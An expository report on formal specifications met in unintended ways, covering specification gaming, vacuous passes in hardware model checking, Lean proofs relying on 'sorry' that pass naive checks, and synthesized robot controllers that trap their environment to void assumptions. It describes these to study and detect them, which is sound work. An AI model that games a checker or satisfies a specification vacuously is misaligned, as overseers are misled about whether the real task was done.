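# Documented cases of formal specifications satisfied in unintended ways

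## What counts as meeting a specification in an unintended way

A formal specification states, in logic or in code, what an output must satisfy, precisely enough for a machine to check. The output can be a circuit, a robot's controller, a program or a mathematical proof. The checker is the software that decides whether the output satisfies the specification. Engineers use formal specifications where mistakes have serious consequences, because a proof covers every input and not just the few that a test tries. *Beyond Type-checking* (Nair, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists aircraft, compilers, cloud services and blockchains among these fields.

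A checker compares an output with the text of a specification, so an output can pass without serving the purpose the text was meant to capture. Machine-learning researchers call this specification gaming. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) collected around 60 examples in *Specification gaming*. In one, researchers wanted a simulated robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over, which raised the bottom face without stacking the blocks.

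That reward was a crude proxy. Formal specifications have also been met in unintended ways, with documented cases in hardware verification, the automatic construction of controllers and programs, and AI theorem proving. One might hope that formal specifications leave less room for this, because the people who write them usually think hard about logic and the checker's verdict is treated as a proof.

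### Three sets and two gaps

Of all the outputs a tool could produce for a task, let W be those that people want, S those that satisfy the specification as written, and C those that the checker accepts. Ideally, the three sets are the same. The specification gap is S \ W, the outputs that satisfy the specification but not its purpose. The checker gap is C \ S, the outputs that the checker accepts even though they don't satisfy the specification. An accepted but unwanted output is in the specification gap if it satisfies the specification and in the checker gap if it doesn't. CSET's *Key Concepts in AI Safety Specification in Machine Learning* draws a similar distinction between what a designer wants, the proxy objective the designer specifies, and what the system does.

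Errors also occur in the other direction. A specification can be so strict that it excludes good outputs, and a checker can run out of time on a correct one. These errors are a nuisance, but people notice them because the tool returns no result.

The word "sound" is easy to misread here because it means different things for specifications and proof checkers. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) calls a specification sound if it rejects no correct behaviour and complete if it rejects incorrect behaviour. *The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems* (Kress-Gazit and Torfah, 2019) likewise calls a specification complete if no implementation that satisfies it is incorrect by the user's intent, meaning the specification gap is empty. Logicians, though, call a proof checker sound when it accepts no false proofs, which is a claim about the checker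 gap.

The specification for an ordinary function is often a contract with a precondition P(x), which defines the inputs the function must handle, and a postcondition Q(x, y), which relates input to output. A function f satisfies the contract if Q(x, f(x)) holds for every x with P(x). Lahiri gives an example that GPT-4 wrote in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, for the task of returning the elements common to two arrays. The postcondition required everything in the result to occur in both arrays, with no duplicates. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but the empty list always satisfies it. Changing an "if" to "if and only if" fixes this by requiring every common element to appear in the result.

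The specification gap is hard to close because nobody can list W in advance. A user who asks for code to "remove duplicates" from [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] may want [1, 2, 3, 4] or [1, 3, 4], and Lahiri argues that only the user can settle which. A checker gap is a more ordinary fault. Both sides of the comparison are formal objects, so a better checker can in principle expose it.

A door lock is a simple example of the specification gap. Suppose the whole specification is that the door never opens for anyone without a valid badge. A door welded shut satisfies this, so a correct checker must accept it. The welded door is a degenerate solution, an output that satisfies the specification while doing little or nothing of what people wanted.

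### Always, eventually, next

The door rule is about behaviour over time, and engineers usually write such rules in linear temporal logic, which Amir Pnueli proposed for verifying programs in 1977. The logic describes a run of a system as an infinite sequence of states, one per time step, and adds a few operators to ordinary "and", "or", "not" and "if":

- G p ("always"): p holds now and at every later step.
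- F p ("eventually"): p holds now or at some later step.
- X p ("next"): p holds at the next step.

Some authors write □ for G and ◇ for F. The operators can be nested, so GF p means that p keeps recurring forever, though the gaps between occurrences can be any length.

If *badge* means "a valid badge is on the reader" and *open* means "the door is open", the rule becomes G(¬badge → X ¬open), meaning that whenever there is no badge, the door is shut at the next step. To rule out the welded door, one could add G(badge → F open), which requires the door to open at some point after each badge. On its own, this formula sets no deadline, so a lock that keeps everyone waiting for a week satisfies it. G(badge → X open) is stricter because it requires the door to open at the next step. It still holds if the reader is broken and no badge ever registers. This is called vacuous satisfaction, where an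 "if A then B" statement is true only because A never occurs.

The first rule and the second differ in kind, and *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) makes the distinction exact. Informally, a safety property requires that some bad thing never happens, and a liveness property requires that some good thing eventually does. Formally, a property is a set P of infinite runs. P is a safety property if every run outside P has a finite beginning that no continuation can turn into a run in P. P is a liveness property if every finite beginning has at least one continuation that gives a run in P. Mutual exclusion, the rule that two processes never use a shared resource at once, is a safety property, and termination is a liveness property. The paper also proves that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, so a specification that includes only one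 of the two is generally incomplete.

A program is partially correct if it never stops in a state that violates its postcondition. This is a safety property, so a program that loops forever satisfies it. Total correctness also requires the program to terminate.

A system that does nothing satisfies every rule that only forbids actions. The newsletter Computer Things goes further and claims that such a system satisfies all safety properties, which explains many degenerate solutions as a rule of thumb but is not strictly true. The rule G(badge → X open) is a safety property by Alpern and Schneider's definition, because one missed step is a violation that nothing later can undo, and the welded door violates it the first time a badge appears. They also count as safety the requirement that a variable differ in any two successive states, which a motionless system violates at once. A deadline is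 another safety property that requires the system to act.

### What synthesis does

In verification, a person builds a system and a tool looks for inputs that make the system violate its specification. In synthesis, the tool constructs the system from the specification. *Satisfiability-Based Methods for Reactive Synthesis from Safety Specifications* (2016) states that this specification may express only what the system shall do, not how. Reactive synthesis constructs systems that run indefinitely and respond to inputs. Controller synthesis constructs a controller for a given "plant", such as a machine or a robot.

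Reactive synthesis is a game in which, at each step, the environment picks the inputs and the system picks the outputs. The system wins if the infinite run satisfies the specification. A synthesis tool searches for a strategy that wins against every environment, and that strategy is the implementation. If none exists, the specification is unrealizable. Kress-Gazit and Torfah's example is an arbiter that shares one resource between two processes. It must eventually answer every request with a grant, but may issue grants only while an external signal is on. An environment that sends one request and then leaves the signal off defeats every strategy. A designer can make the specification realizable by adding an environment assumption, a condition on the surroundings under which the system has to meet its guarantees. Here it is enough to assume that the signal comes on infinitely often.

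Synthesis tools detect specifications that are too strict to implement, but when a specification is too weak, they return an implementation without warning. Kress-Gazit and Torfah drop the external signal and write the obvious requirements for the arbiter: never grant both processes at once, G(¬g₁ ∨ ¬g₂), and answer each request eventually, G(r₁ → F g₁) and G(r₂ → F g₂). A system can satisfy all three formulas by ignoring the requests and granting access to the two processes in turn, forever. The designer presumably wanted grants to depend on requests, but none of the formulas requires this.

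One suggested fix replaces "if" with "if and only if", as in G(r₁ ↔ F g₁), to make the intended design more likely. Under the standard reading of the operators, no implementation can satisfy this formula. If process 1 makes no request at the first step, the formula forbids any grant to it from then on, but if it makes a request at the second step, the formula requires one. The environment can always make those two moves. A synthesis tool would catch this mistake immediately, though it would not have flagged the original one.

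Synthesis also removes a safeguard that verification provides by accident. When a hand-built system fails a check, someone looks at the failing run and decides whether the system or the specification is at fault, so both improve. *Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis* (2014) points out that this cross-check depends on having a system that was built separately. A synthesized system never fails its own specification, so no failing run exposes a mistake in it. Designing the right system becomes a matter of designing the right specification, and someone has to search for errors deliberately, for instance by simulating the result and trying inputs by hand.

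### How Lean checks a proof

Most current AI proofs are in Lean, a proof assistant, which is a programming language for stating theorems and writing proofs that a machine checks. In Lean, a proposition is a type and a proof of it is a term of that type, so checking a proof means checking that the term has that type.

The Lean Language Reference's *Elaboration and Compilation* describes how Lean processes and checks source text. A parser turns the text into a syntax tree, and macro expansion replaces shorthand with more basic syntax. Elaboration then translates the result into Lean's core type theory, a much simpler language, and fills in everything the author left implicit. Most authors don't write proof terms by hand but call tactics, small programs that construct the terms during elaboration. Finally, the kernel, a small type checker written in C++, checks the output of elaboration. The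 kernel would reject a bad term from a faulty tactic, so bugs in tactics do not threaten the soundness of the whole system, according to the manual. Other programmers have independently rewritten the kernel in Rust and in Lean itself, which allows cross-checks.

The kernel checks a proof against the elaborated statement of the theorem, not the text the mathematician typed. If a definition or a piece of notation does not mean what a reader would assume, the kernel still accepts a valid proof of the elaborated statement. A formal statement that does not faithfully express the intended mathematics is a misformalization, and a proof of one falls in the specification gap. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns readers to separate whether a theorem has a valid proof from what its statement means.

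Proofs may also rest on axioms, statements that Lean accepts without proof. Three are standard in Lean mathematics: a form of the axiom of choice, a principle that equivalent propositions are equal, and a rule about quotients. Users can declare others, but Lean cannot check whether those are consistent. The Lean Language Reference's *Axioms* shows in two lines of code that declaring a false statement as an axiom makes it possible to prove 2 = 5.

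Lean includes one axiom of this dangerous kind, `sorryAx`, which can be used to prove any statement. An author who has not finished a proof can write `sorry` in place of the missing part, and Lean records it internally as this axiom. Lean prints a warning but continues. In the Zulip Chat Archive (2024), the record of the Lean community's forum, Kyle Miller explained that people treat such a proof as unfinished only by convention. The warning does not carry over to other theorems that use the unfinished one, and the editor still puts blue check marks beside them. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom that a proof depends on, directly or through other theorems, so its output includes `sorryAx` if any of them relies on `sorry`.

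"Lean accepted it" can mean several things, and the checker gap depends on which one is meant. A script that only looks for error messages will accept a proof containing `sorry`. The manual's strictest procedure uses Comparator, a tool from Lean's developers. A person writes the theorem statement in a trusted file, and Comparator builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, replays it through the kernel or an outside checker, and confirms that it proves exactly the trusted statement. In the Zulip Chat Archive (2025), Jason Rute had asked for a similar tool that would compare a candidate proof with a reference and report the axioms behind each declaration. The manual reserves the full procedure for high-risk settings such as prize competitions and "unaligned AI", and it groups AI proofs that nobody has reviewed with malicious ones. Like any checker, Comparator cannot verify that the person wrote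 the right statement in the trusted file.

### Guaranteed-safe AI

Some proposals would make this machinery central to AI safety. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines a guaranteed-safe AI system as one that comes with a quantitative safety guarantee, built from a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the outside world, including what the modellers are unsure of. The safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. The verifier, the paper's name for the checker, supplies the guarantee that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. This guarantee may be a formal proof or a bound on the probability of a violation. "Safety" here is broader than in Alpern and Schneider's sense and covers the most important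 requirements of any kind, including liveness. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to write a specification without a substantial gap between what it captures and what its writers intended, and the arguments for and against their programme depend partly on how large that gap is in practice. One of their near-term examples is a machine that is provably impossible to log in to without correct credentials. Taken literally, a machine that refuses every login would meet this specification, as in the door lock example.

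### Which cases count

Because stories about loopholes can be embellished in retelling, this report counts an incident as a documented case only if a tool produced the output, a checker accepted it, and informed people judged that it missed the purpose. The first condition excludes hypothetical outputs such as the welded door, and also Kress-Gazit and Torfah's alternating arbiter, which they describe as a possible implementation, not the output of a particular tool. The second excludes failures that the checker caught, as well as the Lego arm, because its reward was a quantity to maximize and no checker ever declared the stacking done.

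The third condition is the most subjective. Informed people are those who wrote the specification, those who had to use the result, or specialists who can tell what the specification was for, and they can disagree. Given the same arbiter specification, a tool may return a design that always serves process 1 first when both requests arrive together. One user may accept this while another thinks it defeats the point of sharing. Krakovna and colleagues concede that unexpected solutions lie on a spectrum, from the flipped block to Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol, and that no objective test separates the bad ones from the good. A surprising output therefore counts only if an informed person has said that it was not what they wanted, preferably with a reason that others can examine.

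Cases also differ in how they came about. In a spontaneous case, an optimizer, meaning any process that searches for outputs that pass, produced the output while performing its task. In a deliberate demonstration, people built the output to show a flaw. Nair and colleagues, for example, wrote a specification by hand. Its postcondition passed every test, accepting all the valid outputs supplied and rejecting all the invalid ones, but its precondition excluded every input the function was supposed to handle. A function could therefore satisfy the specification without doing anything useful. They note that this control exposes a blind spot in the scoring and does not show how often language models make the error.

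A deliberate demonstration proves that a specification can be satisfied in an unintended way. This matters particularly for a proof checker, where one accepted proof of a falsehood is enough to prove everything. But the person who produced the demonstration knew about the flaw and aimed for it, so it is no evidence that a search not aimed at the flaw would reach it. A spontaneous case shows both that the flaw exists and that an actual search reached it, but not how often this happens. Calculating a rate requires knowing how many outputs the tool produced and how many of them somebody inspected, and few reports of single incidents include either number.

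In some borderline cases, a researcher suspects that a specification is weak and gives it to a synthesizer to see what it produces. Because the synthesizer generates the output itself, the result is good evidence of what search does with that kind of gap, but poor evidence of how often engineers leave such gaps in specifications they mean to use.

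## Requirements that hold because their condition never arises

In the 1990s hardware engineers began to check new chip designs with model checkers, programs that examine every state a design can reach and decide whether a temporal-logic formula holds in every run. A model checker usually returns a counterexample, a run that violates the formula, if the formula fails, but most return no evidence if it holds, as Kupferman and Vardi point out in *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking* (2003). Successes therefore get much less scrutiny than failures.

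The formula G(request → F grant) means that every request is eventually granted. If a wiring error prevents any request from occurring, the formula holds vacuously, and the verification tool reports success even if the part of the chip that issues grants does not work.

### A test by replacement

In this example, the requirement would still hold if we replaced "F grant" with any other formula, even "false", because G(request → false) just means that no request ever occurs.

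*A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* (Fisman, Kupferman and colleagues, 2008) uses a general definition of vacuity from earlier work on model checking. Let φ be a formula that a system satisfies, and let ψ be a subformula of φ, meaning any part of φ that is itself a formula. Write φ[ψ ← x] for φ with ψ replaced by a new proposition x. Then ψ does not affect φ in that system if the system satisfies φ[ψ ← x] however the truth value of x varies over time. The system satisfies φ vacuously if at least one subformula does not affect φ in that system.

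When ψ occurs only once, one check covers every value of x. The check uses the value that makes the formula hardest to satisfy, which is constantly false if ψ sits under an even number of negations and constantly true if the number is odd. The condition of an "if" counts as negated, so "request" is replaced with "true", which turns the rule into GF grant. The rule therefore also holds vacuously in a system where grants recur forever, whether or not anyone requests them.

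So the general definition covers more than antecedent failure, the specialists' term for a condition that never arises. It also covers Kress-Gazit and Torfah's alternating arbiter, which satisfies G(r₁ → F g₁) while ignoring r₁, and the welded door. Because the door never opens, the rule G(¬badge → X ¬open) holds even if any other condition replaces the badge condition. A vacuity check would flag both systems, although the model checker accepts them.

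### One formula in five

In 1997, Ilan Beer, Shoham Ben-David, Cindy Eisner and Yoav Rodeh of IBM reported that typically 20% of formulas held vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. In their experience, vacuous passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the environment, which is the engineers' model of the signals that reach the design from outside. A bug in the design can keep a signal from ever rising. A formula can name the wrong signal or apply only to a combination of signals that cannot occur. An environment model can restrict the inputs so severely that a situation never arises, and every formula about that situation then passes.

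The 20% figure summarizes one company's experience with first runs, before engineers had cleaned up their formulas. People designed the hardware in good faith, and no optimizer was searching for designs that would pass, so these are not documented cases in the sense of the previous section. The figure is still useful as a rough baseline for how often formulas written by professionals pass for the wrong reason without such a search.

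Beer and colleagues also gave an efficient algorithm for detecting vacuity, but only for a restricted class of formulas. Kupferman and Vardi extended detection to more expressive logics and proposed a finer check, in which the tool replaces each occurrence of each subformula in turn with the value that makes the formula hardest to satisfy, then reruns the verification. Purandare and Somenzi, in *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae* (2002), objected that Kupferman and Vardi had not addressed whether this finer check was practical or useful.

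What a check finds depends on how it replaces parts of the formula. In grant ∨ (up U grant), p U q ("until") means that q holds at some point and p holds at every step before then. An immediate grant already satisfies up U grant, so the first "grant" is redundant. A check that replaces one occurrence at a time detects this. A check that replaces both together misses it, because the whole formula becomes false when both are replaced with false. Fisman and colleagues conclude from experience in the field that no single definition of vacuity is best for every use.

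### Interesting witnesses

When a formula holds, vacuity detection can also give the engineer an interesting witness to inspect, meaning a run that satisfies the formula non-vacuously. For G(request → F grant), this is a run in which a request occurs and a grant follows. Gurfinkel and Chechik (2004) use nearly the same example.

The tool gets the witness from the vacuity check itself. It replaces "F grant" with "false" and runs the model checker on the resulting formula, G(request → false). If this formula holds, no request ever occurs and the original pass was vacuous. If it fails, the model checker returns a counterexample, a run that contains a request. The original formula holds in every run, so a grant must follow the request in this one. The run therefore shows the original formula holding when a request does occur, and an engineer can read it to check whether the grant came about in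 the intended way.

Gurfinkel and Chechik recommend that vacuity detection accompany every model-checking run. Some current tools offer a simple version of it. Certora's *Checking Specifications*, the documentation of a verifier for smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain), describes a check that adds `assert false` to the end of each rule. This assertion should fail if any input reaches it. If the rule still passes, no input reaches its end, and the verifier's proof of the rule's original assertions covers no inputs.

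In Certora's example, the specification contains the condition `balanceOf(0, token) == 0`, but the contract rejects that call in every state. No starting state satisfies the condition, so any assertion passes vacuously. A theorem with contradictory hypotheses is true for the same reason. According to the documentation, vacuity in real projects often comes from a combination of several requirements, each of which can look reasonable on its own.

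### Idle parts in the specification itself

The checks so far compare a specification with a particular system. In synthesis no system exists until the tool has built one, so designers need a way to find idle parts in the specification alone. Fisman and colleagues call a specification inherently vacuous if it has a subformula that does not affect it in any system that satisfies it. Their example is

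G(busy → F grant) ∧ G(¬busy → F grant).

The formula appears to distinguish a busy system from an idle one, but it requires the same thing in both cases, so it is equivalent to GF grant. Nobody would write this formula by accident, but the paper argues that the same pattern appears in real specifications, where it is hard to track how all the signals relate.

A looser definition of inherent vacuity requires only that every system that satisfies the specification does so vacuously, even if a different part is idle in each. Fisman and colleagues prove that the two definitions are equivalent. If each part of the specification matters in at least one satisfying system, these systems can be combined into a single system that can start as any of them. The combined system satisfies the specification non-vacuously, because for each part it can start as the system in which that part matters. The argument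 needs systems that have more than one possible run. A system with only one run that satisfies "p or q" always does so vacuously, because at least one of the two is true at the start and the other could be anything, yet neither is redundant in the formula.

Because of this result, a tool can detect inherent vacuity from the text alone by looking for a run that satisfies φ but violates φ[ψ ← x]. If no such run exists, ψ has no effect on φ. This check takes at most polynomial space, as does checking whether a formula is satisfiable. When an environment chooses some of the signals, as in reactive synthesis, the worst case rises to doubly exponential time, the same as for deciding whether the specification is realizable.

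Maoz and Shalom (2020), in *Inherent Vacuity for GR(1) Specifications*, looked for parts that have no effect in specifications that researchers use for synthesis. GR(1) is a fragment of linear temporal logic that can express many common requirements and has an efficient synthesis algorithm. A GR(1) specification consists of environment assumptions and system guarantees. Each one constrains the initial state, restricts the steps from one state to the next, or requires some condition to hold infinitely often, which is called a justice requirement.

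A lift specification from that study shows how idle parts arise. Maoz and Shalom print it in full in *Unrealizable Cores for Reactive Systems Specifications* (2021). The lift serves three floors. The variable f is the current floor, and b₁, b₂ and b₃ are true while someone is calling the lift to floors 1, 2 and 3 respectively. Three guarantees are meant to make the lift answer calls. The one for floor 1 is GF(b₁ → f = 1). Because a call stays active until the lift arrives, this guarantee means that no call to floor 1 waits forever. Three more guarantees, GF(f = 1) and its equivalents for floors 2 and 3, make the lift visit every floor infinitely often.

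Whenever the lift is at floor 1, the statement "if b₁ then f = 1" is true, whatever b₁ is. The guarantees about calls therefore add nothing, because the guarantees about visits already imply them. A reader would probably still take the guarantees about calls to be the specification's central requirement.

The lift also shows why deleting the redundant guarantees is not always the right repair. The specification includes a rule that the lift must not move up when nobody is calling it. If nobody ever presses a button, a lift that starts at floor 1 can never reach floor 2, so no system can meet all the guarantees. Deleting the guarantees about calls changes nothing, because they were redundant. Maoz and Shalom list every minimal set of guarantees that makes the specification unrealizable, and each set contains at least one guarantee about visits. If the designer deletes the three guarantees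 about visits, the specification becomes realizable and the guarantees about calls are no longer redundant. The vacuity check finds that one group of guarantees makes the other redundant, but the designer has to decide which group to keep.

In the 2020 study, Maoz and Shalom searched for redundant assumptions and guarantees, and for values in a variable's declared range that the specification makes idle. To show engineers the source of the problem, they also defined a vacuity core, a minimal set of requirements that makes another one redundant. The guarantee of visits to floor 1, for example, is a vacuity core for the call guarantee at that floor. They found that vacuities were common in benchmarks from the literature and that their tool detected them efficiently.

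It is less clear how common such requirements are in industrial specifications, since the field's benchmarks are not a sample of industrial work. *Performance Heuristics for GR(1) Synthesis and Related Algorithms* (2017), by Firman, Maoz and Ringert, describes three widely used benchmarks. One, SYNTECH15, is a set of 78 specifications that third-year undergraduates wrote in a one-semester project class. The other two, AMBA and GenBuf, are systems that GR(1) researchers have studied many times.

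Removing the redundant requirements could also reduce synthesis time significantly. Checking whether a specification is realizable is typically much faster with fewer justice requirements, and three of the lift's six are redundant. *Translation of Temporal Logic for Efficient Infinite-State Reactive Synthesis (Full Version)* (2024) describes a similar problem for systems whose variables can take infinitely many values. In one of its examples, a specification requires a variable x to eventually exceed 10,000, which the other requirements already guarantee. The usual translation into a game does not capture this redundancy, which is then difficult to recover when solving the game.

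An idle requirement does not itself widen the specification gap, because the same systems satisfy the specification with or without it. It is still useful as a warning, because whoever wrote it presumably believed it would rule something out.

### When a vacuous pass is harmless

Engineers expect some vacuous passes. If a controller must satisfy G(fault → F safe_mode) and the engineers verify it in a model where no component fails, the requirement holds vacuously and nobody has made a mistake. Designers may also include redundant requirements deliberately. A building's specification might require that the front door never stand open for more than three minutes, and also that an alarm sound if it stands open for more than five. A system that meets the first requirement never needs the alarm, but the designers may want it in case the door mechanism breaks.

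In *Vacuity in practice* (2015), Ben-David, Copty and colleagues cite reports that verification engineers do not regard every vacuity in practical applications as a problem. They add that some definitions of vacuity need computationally heavy algorithms, so a user may wait a long time for results of no interest.

This seems to conflict with the IBM report that vacuous passes always revealed a real problem, and Ben-David worked on both papers. The checks probably looked for different things. The IBM algorithm handled a restricted class of formulas, and the report described first runs on new designs, where wiring mistakes and overly strict environment models are likely. Checks based on later definitions cover every part of a formula, so they also flag redundancies that no engineer would bother to fix.

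The objection shows that a vacuous pass need not indicate a mistake, but such a pass is no evidence that the requirement's consequence works. The fault handler in the example could be badly broken and the proof would still succeed. To find out whether the handler works, the engineers have to add faults to the model and run the check again.

A vacuity check can show whether a given part of a formula affects the result in a given system. It cannot show whether the condition should arise, because it gives the same result for the fault handler and the miswired request signal. When the condition never arises, the check also cannot show whether to change the design, the formula, the environment model or, in synthesis, a system that prevents the condition by its own actions.

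A non-vacuous pass is also limited evidence, since one suitable run is enough to show that a part of the formula matters. A door that opens for the first valid badge and then jams shut forever satisfies G(¬badge → X ¬open). The badge condition affects the result because the door opens once, so the check that flags the welded door would accept this one. Certora likewise calls its vacuity check useful but a poor measure of coverage, meaning how much of a program's behaviour the specification constrains.

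## Synthesized systems that block their environment

A synthesized system can make a requirement pass vacuously through its own actions, whereas in a hand-built design a vacuous pass often results from a mistake, such as a miswired signal. The synthesized system's specification requires certain behaviour only if the environment meets certain assumptions, so the system can satisfy the specification without that behaviour by making one of the assumptions false.

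### Assumptions imply guarantees

Most of the published examples use GR(1), the fragment of linear temporal logic with an efficient synthesis algorithm. A GR(1) specification has the form

assumptions → guarantees.

GR(1) synthesis needs only singly exponential time, compared with doubly exponential time for full linear temporal logic.

A specification that says the assumptions imply the guarantees is violated only when the assumptions hold and the guarantees fail. In *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014) show this in a table that gives the system a payoff of 0 in that case and 1 in the other three. The system therefore gets the same payoff for violating an assumption and failing its guarantees as it does when both hold. They compare the system to a coach who promises the team's owners a win as long as no player gets injured. The coach can keep this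 promise by working hard, or by injuring one of the players in the last few minutes.

Designers can't simply replace the implication with a stronger formula. A specification that required the guarantees without the assumptions would usually be unrealizable. One that required both the assumptions and the guarantees would also be unrealizable, because the environment could defeat every strategy by violating an assumption.

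### A robot in a doorway

Ehlers, Könighofer and Bloem (2015), in *Synthesizing Cooperative Reactive Mission Plans*, illustrate the problem with a robot and a door. In a simple version, the robot has to keep carrying parcels through the door, and the specification is

(G(blocked → X ¬open) ∧ GF open) → GF delivered.

Here *open* means the door is open, *blocked* means the robot is standing in the doorway, and *delivered* means the robot has just carried a parcel through. One assumption is that a sensor keeps the door shut while something is in the way. The other is that the door opens infinitely often. At each step the environment moves the door, then the robot sees the door and moves. The robot can cross only while the door is open, and it crosses in a single step without stopping in the doorway.

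No strategy could work without the assumption GF open, which states that the door opens infinitely often, because the environment could keep the door shut forever. Under this assumption, the robot can wait beside the door, cross when it opens, and repeat this on the other side. If both assumptions hold, the robot makes infinitely many deliveries.

Suppose that the robot enters the doorway at the first step and stays there, so that *blocked* is true at every step. If the door opens at any later step, this violates G(blocked → X ¬open), because the robot was in the doorway one step earlier. If the door never opens again, this violates GF open. One of the two assumptions therefore fails on every run, which makes the implication true. The robot never delivers anything, but its strategy satisfies the specification, and a synthesis tool may return it.

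The vacuity check from model checking would flag this robot, because the implication still holds in every run after we replace "GF delivered" with "false".

### Why the standard algorithm treats blocking as waiting

A GR(1) tool starts by computing the positions from which the system can win. With one assumption GF a and one guarantee GF g, these are the positions in

νZ. μY. νX. Pre((g ∧ Z′) ∨ Y′ ∨ (¬a ∧ X′)).

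X, Y and Z stand for sets of positions, and the prime marks the position after the next move. Pre(T) is the set of positions from which the system can force the next position to be in T, whatever the environment does. The tool computes a set marked μ by starting with no positions and adding more until nothing changes. It computes a set marked ν by starting with all positions and removing some until nothing changes. Specialists call this a 3-nested fixed point because the three computations are nested inside one another.

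The large brackets list the moves that the system may make. It can achieve g and reach a position from which it can still win (Z), get closer to g (Y), or wait while a is false (X). The algorithm has to allow waiting, because a robot may need to stand beside a closed door for a long time. But X requires only that the system can keep waiting until it makes progress or a becomes true. A robot beside the door and a robot in the doorway both meet this condition. Ehlers and colleagues explain that the computation does not distinguish between waiting for an event that can still happen and preventing it.

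The tool then ranks positions by how early the computation found them and builds a strategy that prefers early ones. In the doorway game, the computation finds the position beside the door and the position in the doorway in the same round, so the ranking does not favor stepping aside.

Ehlers and colleagues also note that the system can win immediately by making a move that leaves the environment with no legal move. The algorithm finds such positions in its first round, so the strategy sometimes traps the environment instead of making progress.

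### Examples worked out by hand

In *Synthesis of Live Behaviour Models* (2010), D'Ippolito, Braberman and colleagues call systems of this kind anomalous controllers. One of their examples is a factory cell in which a robot arm moves products between an in tray, an oven, a drill, a press and an out tray. The arm must apply the tools in the right order and never let the drill and the press run at the same time. The specification also assumes that raw products of two types each arrive infinitely often, and requires the cell to finish infinitely many of each type.

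To keep the model finite, D'Ippolito and colleagues let each product become raw again after the arm puts it on the out tray, so new arrivals depend on the arm. If the arm never moves, the supply of raw products runs out, the assumption fails, and the specification holds. They point out that a robot that does nothing could be a solution. For a reduced version with one tool, though, their program returned a controller that processes both types of product in turn, apparently without any change to close the loophole.

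Bloem and colleagues give an even smaller example, with requests r and grants g:

(GF r ∧ G(r → X(¬r W g))) → G(r → X g).

The operator W ("weak until") means that no new request can occur before a grant, even if no grant ever comes. The environment must make infinitely many requests (GF r) but never repeat one before a grant, and the system must grant each request at the next step. A system that never grants anything satisfies the formula, because after one request the environment can never make another, which violates GF r.

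GR(1) tools rule out this strategy because they interpret the implication more strictly. The system must obey its safety guarantees for as long as the environment has obeyed its safety assumptions, even if the environment later fails a liveness assumption. The system here breaks G(r → X g) one step after the first request, when the environment has not violated any safety assumption. But if the guarantee is G(r → F g), which sets no deadline, no single step violates it. Bloem and colleagues show that the system can then win by never granting anything, even under the strict interpretation. The strict interpretation also permits the robot to block the doorway, because standing still breaks no safety guarantee.

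### Strategies that tools returned

Neither of these papers reports that a tool returned the unwanted strategy. Two later studies do, both with slugs, a GR(1) synthesis tool.

Ehlers and colleagues specified a robot that patrols between two cells of a 15 × 8 grid, which it shares with a moving obstacle that can stand for a person or another robot. Neither may step towards the other when they are in adjacent cells, and the designers assumed that the obstacle eventually moves away if the two stay next to each other for long. When the obstacle stands still in the lower left corner, the robot that the synthesis tool slugs produced often moves to trap it there instead of heading for its target, unless the target is already very close. A trapped obstacle can never move away, so the assumption fails and the robot no longer has to patrol.

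*Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) uses the example of a robot in a maze three cells wide and two high. Walls separate the upper and lower cells in the left and right columns, so the only way between the rows is through the middle column. The robot must visit the lower right and upper left corners infinitely often. It shares the maze with an obstacle, actually another robot, which the specification assumes visits the other two corners infinitely often. In the intended strategy, the robot waits for the obstacle to pass and then uses the middle column.

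slugs returned a different strategy. If the obstacle moves to the upper row, the robot goes to the lower left corner, one of the two that the obstacle has to visit, and stays there forever. If the obstacle doesn't start moving at once, the robot parks in the middle passage and shuts it in. The robot never completes its own patrol in either case. When the researchers enlarged the maze, the standard algorithm returned a blocking strategy at every size they reported, up to 63 columns.

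Both strategies are documented cases, but the researchers chose the examples to illustrate a known problem, so the examples don't show how often blocking happens in ordinary use. Majumdar and colleagues write that tools such as slugs regularly produce such strategies, but give no rate.

In *On Well-Separation of GR(1) Specifications*, Maoz and Ringert (2016) examined 79 specifications and found that they commonly allow a system to force the environment to violate the specification's assumptions about it. Because this result counts specifications that allow this blocking, it doesn't show how many synthesized systems would actually block.

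Whether blocking is a fault also depends on the application. Bloem and colleagues accept that the designer may have intended it if the environment really is an adversary. Blocking is clearly a fault when the "environment" is the rest of the same machine, or a person who shares a corridor with a robot.

### Assumptions that the system cannot break

One remedy is to write assumptions that the system cannot falsify. Specialists call a specification with such assumptions well-separated. To check this, a tool keeps the assumptions, removes the system's initial and safety guarantees, and replaces its liveness guarantee with "false". The system can then win the game only by making an assumption fail. If it can do so from any reachable position, the original specification is not well-separated.

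The robot wins the modified doorway game by standing in the doorway. Maoz and Ringert also show how to compute a core, a minimal set of assumptions that causes the problem. Here the core contains both assumptions. Without the sensor rule, the door could open while the robot stood in the way, and without GF open, the door could stay shut without violating an assumption.

The designer can repair the specification by changing GF open to GF(open ∨ blocked), which lets the door stay shut while the robot is in the way. Both assumptions then hold even if the robot stands in the doorway forever, so a robot that does this violates the specification by failing to deliver. Ehlers and colleagues acknowledge that this exception solves the problem for the door. They object that a realistic specification may need many exceptions, which are hard to find, and that listing them all would defeat the purpose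 of synthesis.

The factory cell needs a similar change. D'Ippolito and colleagues suggest assuming that each product placed on the out tray eventually returns to the in tray, so that an idle arm no longer breaks the assumption. This assumption alone is too weak, because an environment that never supplies any products also satisfies it. The designer would also have to assume that the first products arrive.

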